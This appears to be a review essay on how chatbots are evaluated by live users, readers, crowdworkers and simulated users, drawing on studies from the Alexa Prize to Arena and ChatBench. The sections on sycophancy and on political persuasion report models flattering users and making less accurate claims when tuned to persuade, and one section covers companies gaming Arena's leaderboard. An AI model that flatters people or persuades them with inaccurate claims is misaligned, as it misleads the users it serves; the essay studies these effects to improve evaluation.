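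One team entered equivalent systems in both tracks. In the static track, its two systems tied for first with another system, at an average of 4.28. In the interactive track, they came first and second with 4.15 and 4.14, ahead of a system with 4.08. For this team at least, rating live conversations didn't reverse the static result.

Mehri and colleagues call agreement in DSTC9's static track strong because each rating correlated with the mean rating at 0.58. The interactive figure was 0.57. These figures may not show agreement, because if the mean included the rating itself, three unrelated ratings would also each correlate with it at about 1/√3, or 0.58. The systems' averages can still be dependable, because each one combines hundreds of ratings.

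### Amazon's customers and Amazon's employees

The Alexa Prize, a university competition that Amazon ran in 2017, put chatbots into a product that people already had at home. A customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of 15 unnamed bots at random and could stop at any time. Alexa then asked the customer to rate, from 1 to 5, how they felt about speaking with that bot again (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018, *Conversational AI*).

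More than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered as judges. They talked to the bots under the same random allocation and rated how coherent and engaging each conversation was. The employees' ranking of the bots correlated with the customers' at 0.93, but the employees' average rating was 20% lower.

In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018), customers gave an average rating of 3.0 and recruited "engagement evaluators" gave 2.4. Both groups rated conversations they had held themselves, so this compares two kinds of participant, but the groups also answered different questions. The paper suggests that people rate a bot lower when they examine it specifically for how engaging it is. Frequent users, who had talked to the same bot at least twice, gave an average of 2.8. They answered the ordinary customer question, so the wording can't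 explain why their ratings were also lower than the customer average.

Ji and colleagues object that the 0.93 correlation is hard to interpret because Amazon did not say how many judgements it was based on. Venkatesh and colleagues report the same correlation and the same 20% gap, with more than 10,000 conversations from over 2,000 engagement evaluators. They call these evaluators recruited Alexa users, not employees, so the two papers may describe overlapping or separate groups. Ten thousand conversations would be plenty for 15 bots, but with so few bots, a 95% confidence interval around 0.93 still runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.98.

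A team could therefore rely on recruited judges to find the best bot, but not to decide whether a bot was good enough for customers. According to *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020), the competition's grand challenge was a 20-minute conversation rated at least 4 out of 5. If judges are 20% harsher, they would give 3.2 to a bot that customers rate at 4.0.

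Customers' ratings were also noisier, with a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with about 1 for the crowdworker ratings that Smith and colleagues collected. To detect a difference of 0.3 between two bots, researchers would need about 392 rated conversations per bot from customers, instead of 175 from crowdworkers. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that some customers wanted accurate answers while others wanted a sympathetic listener. A study that assigns everyone the same purpose removes this variation, which is part of how people use the product.

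*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that Alexa conversations averaged about 2.5 minutes and that only about a tenth lasted more than ten minutes. It found no relationship between a conversation's length and its rating, although DSTC9's organisers found a correlation of 0.94. The two results are compatible because DSTC9's figure compares averages for whole systems. Venkatesh and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.81, between the bots' typical conversation length and their average ratings. People may spend more time with better bots on the whole, even if some leave good conversations early for reasons unrelated to the bot.

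Even these customers were not entirely spontaneous, because Amazon advertised the competition by email and on social media and asked people to help the university teams. Before the semifinals, it also sent more customers to the better-rated bots, which spared people some bad conversations but gave the weaker bots less data.

### Playing someone else

Deploying a chatbot exposes real people to its mistakes, so Cho and colleagues had 28 crowdworkers play the Reddit users who needed moderating. The researchers told the workers that the moderator might be a bot or a human, to reduce any prejudice against bots.

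In an appendix, Cho and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that people can role-play effectively, citing research in which people learned real skills by acting out a situation. They also argue that simulations have led to conclusions about real life, citing the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, and Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. They reason that their workers resemble Reddit users more closely than the Stanford students resembled the guards at Abu Ghraib, whose behaviour showed parallels with the students'.

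The second step is weaker than the first. Milgram's participants believed they were giving someone real electric shocks, so they were not pretending. The Stanford students stayed in their roles for days, while Cho's workers sent three messages. Both experiments also concerned how people behave. But Cho and colleagues need workers to report how a moderator affected them, and a worker who convincingly imitates an angry man may not know what would calm him down.

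Participants who liked their character reported more influence from the moderator, but Cho and colleagues found almost the same pattern among readers, who had not played a character. The readers' correlations were 0.39 for cooperation and 0.43 for respect, compared with 0.37 for both among participants. Acting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. Some of the Reddit users may have seemed more reasonable, which made it easier to believe that a moderator had swayed them.

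Some participants reported emotional strain, which the consent form had warned them about. The strain could also affect the results, because a worker who dislikes being abusive may soften the part and make the moderator look more successful. Researchers could test the role-play by inviting people whose own comments had caused trouble to continue those arguments, then comparing their ratings with those of people who acted the same parts.

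### Arena's visitors

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a free public website for comparing language models, avoids role-play by letting people ask whatever they want. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for model A, model B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

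Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 from more than 90,000 people by January 2024, according to its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024). By spring 2025 the total had passed 3 million. The site turns votes into scores with a statistical model in which, on the usual scale, the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' scores. A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of votes that have a winner.

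Arena's visitors choose their own questions, as product users do, but they don't have to send a second message. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe Arena as measuring isolated answers in single-turn or short exchanges. If a visitor votes after one answer, the model has not influenced anything the visitor wrote, so the vote is closer to a static rating by the person who asked the question than to the longer live evaluations described earlier.

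Petrova and colleagues criticize Arena because its visitors are self-selected, often judge after very little interaction, and cast a single vote that doesn't record why they preferred a model. The researchers work for Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in an alternative to Arena. Their criticisms are still reasonable. Anonymous volunteers may well differ from the public, and Arena would need to know more about them to correct for any difference.

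*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that companies gain an advantage in Arena's rankings by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. It illustrates this with a gain of about 100 points. Arena replied that the 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation, and that real gains are minimal because new votes keep arriving after release.

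Both sides could be partly right, because choosing the best of several versions has two effects. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, but new votes will gradually correct it. If voters like some versions more than others, the company will also tend to pick a more popular one, and new votes won't remove that advantage. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators call it "a positive thing" if testing helps models satisfy millions of people's preferences. This defence is weaker if what voters prefer differs from what users need.

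The model that voters rate on Arena can differ from the one the company releases, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (Willison, 2025). They added the publicly released version to the site and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, a company must confirm in writing that an unreleased model is identical to the one it intends to release. This prevents a company from earning a score with one model and releasing another, but the company can still choose the most popular of several candidates.

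The Decoder also reports the finding that Arena had deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation. Removing models can affect the scores of those that remain. If two models have never been compared directly, Arena has to compare them through shared opponents, and it loses some of those links when it removes old models.

### A sample with known ages and politics

Petrova and colleagues built HUMAINE as an alternative to Arena and recruited 23,404 people through Prolific to compare 28 models. They paid £9 an hour, or about £2.25 for the typical 15-minute task. Participants chose their own topics, sent each message to two unnamed models at once, and compared the models on four qualities and overall.

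Sending both models identical messages makes the comparison fair but the conversation less natural. Suppose one model asks Nora how long Biscuit is alone, and the other asks whether he starts howling immediately. She has to answer both questions in one message or ignore one model's question. Petrova and colleagues accepted this limit because separate conversations could have become too different to compare.

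Participants came from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and the results were weighted to match the US and UK populations. Weighting can change which model wins. Suppose 60% of people under 35 prefer model A to model B, but only 45% of older people do. If 70% of the sample is under 35, A wins with 0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 45 = 55.5%. If only 30% of the population is under 35, the weighted figure is 49.5%, and B narrowly wins.

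Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. But Americans aged 18 to 34 ranked Mistral's Magistral Medium first, so a study that recruited only them would have had a different winner. Among people aged 55 and over, Magistral came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Some movement by chance was inevitable because many lower-ranked models had almost the same score. But the groups had broadly similar numbers of comparisons, so chance should have affected all three groupings about equally. The larger shifts by age therefore probably reflect real differences in taste.

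Weighting can correct for having too many young participants, but not for differences between 60-year-olds on Prolific and 60-year-olds who would never join such a site. Participants chose their own topics, but some kinds of use were still rare. A language model classified only 2.4% of the conversations as requests for technical assistance, while health was the most common subject at 12.9%.

People also found some qualities hard to judge in conversations of their own choosing. They declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, but an overall tie only 10% of the time. Someone who asks two models for a soup recipe may learn which one writes better but not which one is safer. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing safety in specially designed situations, although these would make the conversations less spontaneous.

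### What the research interface leaves out

Petrova and colleagues accessed the models with default settings through an API, which lets other software use a model. People who use ChatGPT or Gemini instead get a product built around the model, with hidden instructions and often memory and web search. Alexa's customers were also rating a whole product. The bots received Amazon's transcription of the customer's speech, so a transcription error could make a sensible bot look confused.

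In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and through their ordinary chat websites. They tested seven systems on nine standard benchmarks, five times each. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers were slightly more consistent across runs.

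The order of the systems changed too. On a test of common sense, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but lost 88.3% to 89.0% on the website. Across the nine benchmarks, the API and website rankings had an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.11 on a test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on one where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. A research interface is therefore more likely to rank models in the wrong order when their scores are close.

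When Wang and colleagues tried to copy the product's settings by adding publicly circulated versions of its hidden instructions, the average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The companies may also have served slightly different models on their websites. The tests used single questions, so the gap in a real conversation could be larger or smaller. The researchers had also turned off memory and, where possible, web search, two of the features that most distinguish a product from a bare model.

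Awan and colleagues surveyed users about whole products in late 2025 and received 388 responses, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Average satisfaction was almost identical for Claude (3.80 out of 5), ChatGPT (3.78) and DeepSeek (3.78), but people had different reasons for using them. ChatGPT's users gave its interface the highest importance, at 4.06, whereas DeepSeek's users gave theirs 3.00. Grok's users cared most about its content policy. The frustrations people described included message limits (9%) and slow replies (8%), and 12% of those who named a missing feature wanted memory that lasted between conversations.

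This was a sample of enthusiasts, and nearly 80% of those who described their habits used AI chat almost every day. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT also rated it higher, at 4.16 on average, than those who had started with another tool, who rated it 2.82. Habit may explain part of that gap. People who disliked ChatGPT may also have been more likely to stop using it if it was their first tool, which would leave mostly satisfied users in that group.

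Hiding the models' names, as Arena and HUMAINE do, reduces the influence of habit and reputation, so it's easier to tell which model gives better answers. But a 15-minute test with two unnamed models can't show whether Nora would run out of free messages halfway through a training plan, or would have to explain every week that Biscuit is nine.

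## What does live use reveal about current language models, and can simulated users reveal it too?

Besides asking people to rate a conversation, researchers can measure what people achieve, believe or intend to do after it. Few studies that do this compare participants with people who only read the transcript. Some compare people who use a model with the same model answering test questions alone, which shows whether its test score predicts how well people do with its help. Others compare a conversation with a written message, which shows whether the conversation changes people more. Neither comparison can show whether readers would have judged the same conversations differently.

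### Medical advice

Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study of medical advice with 1,298 members of the public. On their own, the language models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Test cases are already formulated, so they leave out the patient's task of deciding which symptoms to mention and how to describe them. That paper calls this omission the "preformulation gap".

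The loss of about 60 points could happen at several stages. A person may leave out a symptom, the model may misunderstand the description, or the person may settle on another condition even though the model named the right one. The two percentages don't show how much each stage contributes. They also don't show whether the models helped, because that depends on how well people do without one.

### Turning a test into a conversation

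*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides data that can separate some of these stages. Its 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning come from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. In the main study, 650 Prolific workers each answered three questions alone and nine with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Workers earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Some could use the chatbot straight away, while others first had to try each question themselves.

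Each model also answered every question 50 times, with the full text and all the answer options. Without users involved, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they had tried the question themselves first.

A rough calculation suggests why. Only 34% of the conversations went the way the test assumes, with the person typing in almost the exact question and submitting the model's answer. Suppose the models differ by 25 points in those conversations and people do equally well with either model in the rest. The overall gap is then 8.5 points (0.34 × 25). The second assumption is too simple, but the calculation shows how a large difference between models can mostly disappear when people ask in their own way.

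When people answered wrongly, the model had usually not given them the right answer. In more than 300 conversations, someone gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times on its own. GPT-4o told the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, gave no clear answer in 43%, and gave a wrong one in 21%. In 69% of them, the person's first real message was not a close copy of the question. Many people asked something related but left out information the model needed.

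The chatbots still did more good than harm. Among people who tried the question first, 54% of wrong answers became right after the chat and 10% of right answers became wrong. If these rates are the same for everyone, a person who gets a share p right alone will get

0.90p + 0.54(1 − p)

right with the chatbot. Someone who starts at 50% reaches 72%, and the chatbot stops helping only when p is above about 84%.

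The workers were assigned these questions, so they had less reason to care about the answers than someone who needed them. Chang and colleagues also accessed the models through an API instead of the ordinary chat products. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared API and chat product access for GPT-5.3 Instant on tests of bias and safety and found differences in accuracy of about 2 or 3 points.

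### Feeling helped and being helped

ChatBench built on a framework for deciding what to measure from *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The framework sorts measures by whether they concern the final output or the process, reflect the user's view or an outsider's, and capture quality or preference. Standard tests cover only one of the eight combinations, an outsider's assessment of the quality of the output.

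Lee and colleagues tried the framework on five tasks with Jurassic-1 Jumbo and three versions of GPT-3. In one task, 350 crowdworkers each spent at least 30 minutes on a crossword with a model as their "AI Teammate". Workers rated TextDavinci, one of the GPT-3 versions, the most helpful on all five puzzles, but its users filled in significantly more correct letters on only one. On another puzzle, people did worse with TextDavinci than with models rated less helpful. Lee and colleagues suspect that workers found fluent, confident answers helpful even when they were wrong.

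In casual conversations, users rated TextDavinci above Davinci, a plainer version, for fluency, good sense and most other qualities. But they were equally inclined to keep talking to both, perhaps because Davinci's replies responded more specifically to what they had said.

The framework's question-answering results are less convincing. A small model called TextBabbage was the least accurate on nutrition questions on its own but tied for the best result when people used it. There were only six nutrition questions, though, and across all subjects people scored 69% with TextDavinci and 48% to 54% with the other models. ChatBench gives stronger evidence that use changes how models compare, because it has far more questions.

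### Do people prefer a model that flatters them?

People ask chatbots about disputes in which they may be at fault, as well as about things with correct answers, such as crosswords. Suppose Nora has shouted at a neighbour who complained about her greyhound's howling, and she asks a chatbot whether she should apologise. She may prefer to hear that she did nothing wrong.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of flattery, or sycophancy, in both written and live form. In the written experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes from Reddit and imagined they were the poster. They then read an AI reply that either took the poster's side or said, as the top Reddit comment had, that the poster was wrong.

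In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had instructions to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were with the flattering model than with the critical one.

| Measure | Written scenario | Live chat |
|---|---|---|
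| Belief that they had been in the right (1–7) | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7) | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

The effects on people's judgement were smaller in the live chats, but this doesn't show that conversation weakens the effect of flattery. People in the live chats already had an opinion about their own conflict, whereas readers were forming one about a stranger's. Live participants could also argue with the critical model. A cleaner comparison would show readers the live conversations and ask them to answer the same questions as if they were the participant.

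It is also unclear how much of the difference came from flattery. Both experiments compared a model that took the user's side with one that took the other side, so the critical model may have made people doubt themselves as much as the flattering one reassured them. A third group with a neutral model would have helped separate the two effects.

The live ratings still show a problem with using satisfaction as a measure. People rated the flattering model higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, although it left them less willing to apologise or change. Participants described the flattering and critical models as objective about equally often. Whether the flattering model served people worse depends on who was at fault. The written disputes at least had a Reddit verdict, but nobody judged the live conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

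*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from a larger set of conversations. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four unnamed models side by side about subjects including their values and emotional wellbeing. GPT-5.4 then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. People rated conversations 2.25 points higher out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy, after the researchers controlled for length and the other traits. The increase was larger for specific, concrete replies, at 4.88 points, so people don't reward flattery alone.

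### Conversation against a written message

Researchers can compare live and fixed text more closely in political persuasion, because they can ask for the same opinion before and after each. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked to a model that tried to change their minds, then rated the statements again. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word persuasive message from the same model.

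Talking with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than reading a message it wrote. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52%). The written messages therefore moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

The conversations were also much longer, averaging nine minutes and seven turns, while most people can read a 200-word message in about a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points. If that association were causal, about ten more claims would be enough to explain GPT-4o's advantage in conversation, without any benefit from answering the person's objections. To test this, researchers could give readers a written message as long and as full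 of claims as a typical conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite debaters, four of them world champions. Its second study took a similar precaution by limiting the AI to human-like message length and writing speed.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A change of opinion is not harmful in itself, but a participant can report one without knowing that it rests on a false claim, so someone else has to check the transcript.

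### Can a language model play the user?

Studies like these need hundreds or thousands of people, so many researchers use simulated users instead. Kirk and colleagues tested this substitution by having GPT-4o stand in for each of their participants. GPT-4o received the person's demographic details and statements about their values and how they wanted AI to behave. In one version, it read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

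The researchers compared each simulated ranking with the person's own. Four models make six pairs, and the score for one comparison is

τ = (C − D) / 6

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and guessing averages 0. For a benchmark, Kirk and colleagues also compared people's rankings with the scores that the same people had given the models.

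| Compared with the person's ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | about 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32% |
| The person's own scores | 0.57 | about 79% | 69% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |

GPT-4o therefore predicted individual people's preferences poorly, especially when it had to hold the conversation itself. Yet the overall strengths of the four models, estimated from all the rankings, correlated at 0.98 or more between simulated and real users. As with the human readers of empathetic chatbots, averaging hid most of the individual errors. Four models are very few for a correlation, though, and the version of GPT-4o that read people's conversations put the top two models in the wrong order.

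When GPT-4o ranked its own conversations, it put the model shown first at the top 44.9% of the time and the model shown last at the top only 7.2% of the time. People did so 24.1% and 28.6% of the time. Random ordering protected the overall result from GPT-4o's large bias, but a researcher who always listed the same model first could easily have picked the wrong winner.

The simulated conversations also differed in ways that averaging can't correct. GPT-4o tended to bring up familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, whereas people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. It also wrote polished messages and kept agreeing with the models. A flattering message from the user tended to make the model's next reply more flattering in real conversations but less flattering in simulated ones. A study that relied on these simulated users would therefore get the direction of that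 effect wrong.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues gave it only a written profile. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 31 simulators, including GPT-5.1 and models trained to imitate users. The simulators and 451 Prolific workers played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with GPT-5.2 always acting as the customer-service agent.

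The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% with the easiest. Simulated customers tended to give their details early and stay polite when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Real customers more often gave too little information or lost patience, which made the agent's job harder.

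The agent did worse with the specially trained simulators than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the task instructions. Even if the agent succeeded about as often with a simulator as with people, the simulator might not be realistic, since it could be too helpful in some conversations and too confused in others.

Zhou and colleagues measured realism more broadly by averaging six scores for how closely a simulator matched people in communication style, information sharing, clarification, reactions to errors, task success and ratings. Different groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

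Simulators also gave generous ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and was more willing to use it again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. Of the conversations that failed the automatic check of the company's database, people considered 70.6% successful. Some people may have accepted a valid solution that the check marked as a failure, while others may not have noticed that the agent had booked the wrong thing.

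The people in this experiment were also playing assigned customers, and someone who had really lost money on a flight might have been even less patient. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) used similar tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and also concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

### Can training make them more realistic?

Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Making a simulator sound human may not be enough either. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), simulated participants played a board game with an AI assistant. With fourteen examples of real messages, the simulated participants' similarity to people in writing style rose from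 0.88 to 0.97. The simulation then reproduced some patterns from the human conversations, such as that requests for a solution led to correct answers, but not what happened when people thought aloud. To test cause and effect, the researchers went back to the real participants' messages.

Training on real conversations worked better for Chang and colleagues. They had GPT-4o play the ChatBench user before and after training it on people's conversations about 237 of the questions, and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how well each method predicted which questions people would get right with each chatbot.

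| Correlation with people's accuracy | GPT-4o as chatbot | Llama as chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers alone, with no user | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Trained simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator predicted people's results less accurately than a test with no user. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how often they would succeed. Training corrected much of this, but for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly more accurate than the test with no user. It also depended on thousands of human conversations, and Chang and colleagues tested it only on the same kinds of question with the same two chatbots.

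### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users have matched people most closely when the task is narrow and the aim is to rank models. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that in the earlier SimulatorArena project, simulators with user profiles ranked assistants much as people did for maths tutoring and document writing.

Simulated users can also find failures before a release. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated patients, based on real conversations and checked by local teams, for testing medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. The tests exposed unsafe behaviour, which the developers then reduced by changing the instructions and the way the system handled messages. Such failures are worth fixing even if the patient was artificial. Finding no failures is less informative, because real patients vary more in language and literacy and have longer conversations. The developers therefore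 recommend monitoring the chatbots in live use as well.

A simulated patient can also give every doctor the same case. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned a simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% of them correctly and the models 27%, although the models asked more questions. This tests how well a model collects information, but not whether a worried person would understand the diagnosis or act on it, so it covers only part of what may have gone wrong for Bean's participants.

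It is hard even to judge how realistic simulated mental health patients are. *VERA-MH* (2026) notes that the clinicians who have rated simulated conversations for realism may be most familiar with therapy sessions, and that people talk to chatbots more directly than to therapists. Ratings from people who have used a chatbot for mental health problems, or a comparison with their real conversations, would be more relevant.

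The most serious limitation of simulated users is that they can't show how a conversation affects a real person. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. A language model judged whether the tested models had shown behaviours that experts or earlier research link to benefit or harm. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. In a sample of conversations, the majority of experts agreed with the automatic judge 83.3% of the time.

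These results describe only what the models wrote. If a model tells a simulated Nora that she owes her neighbour nothing, a judge can identify the flattery, but we need studies like Cheng's to measure how it would affect a real Nora's willingness to apologise. Researchers could have people hold some of the same conversations and check whether the models with better scores also had better effects on them.
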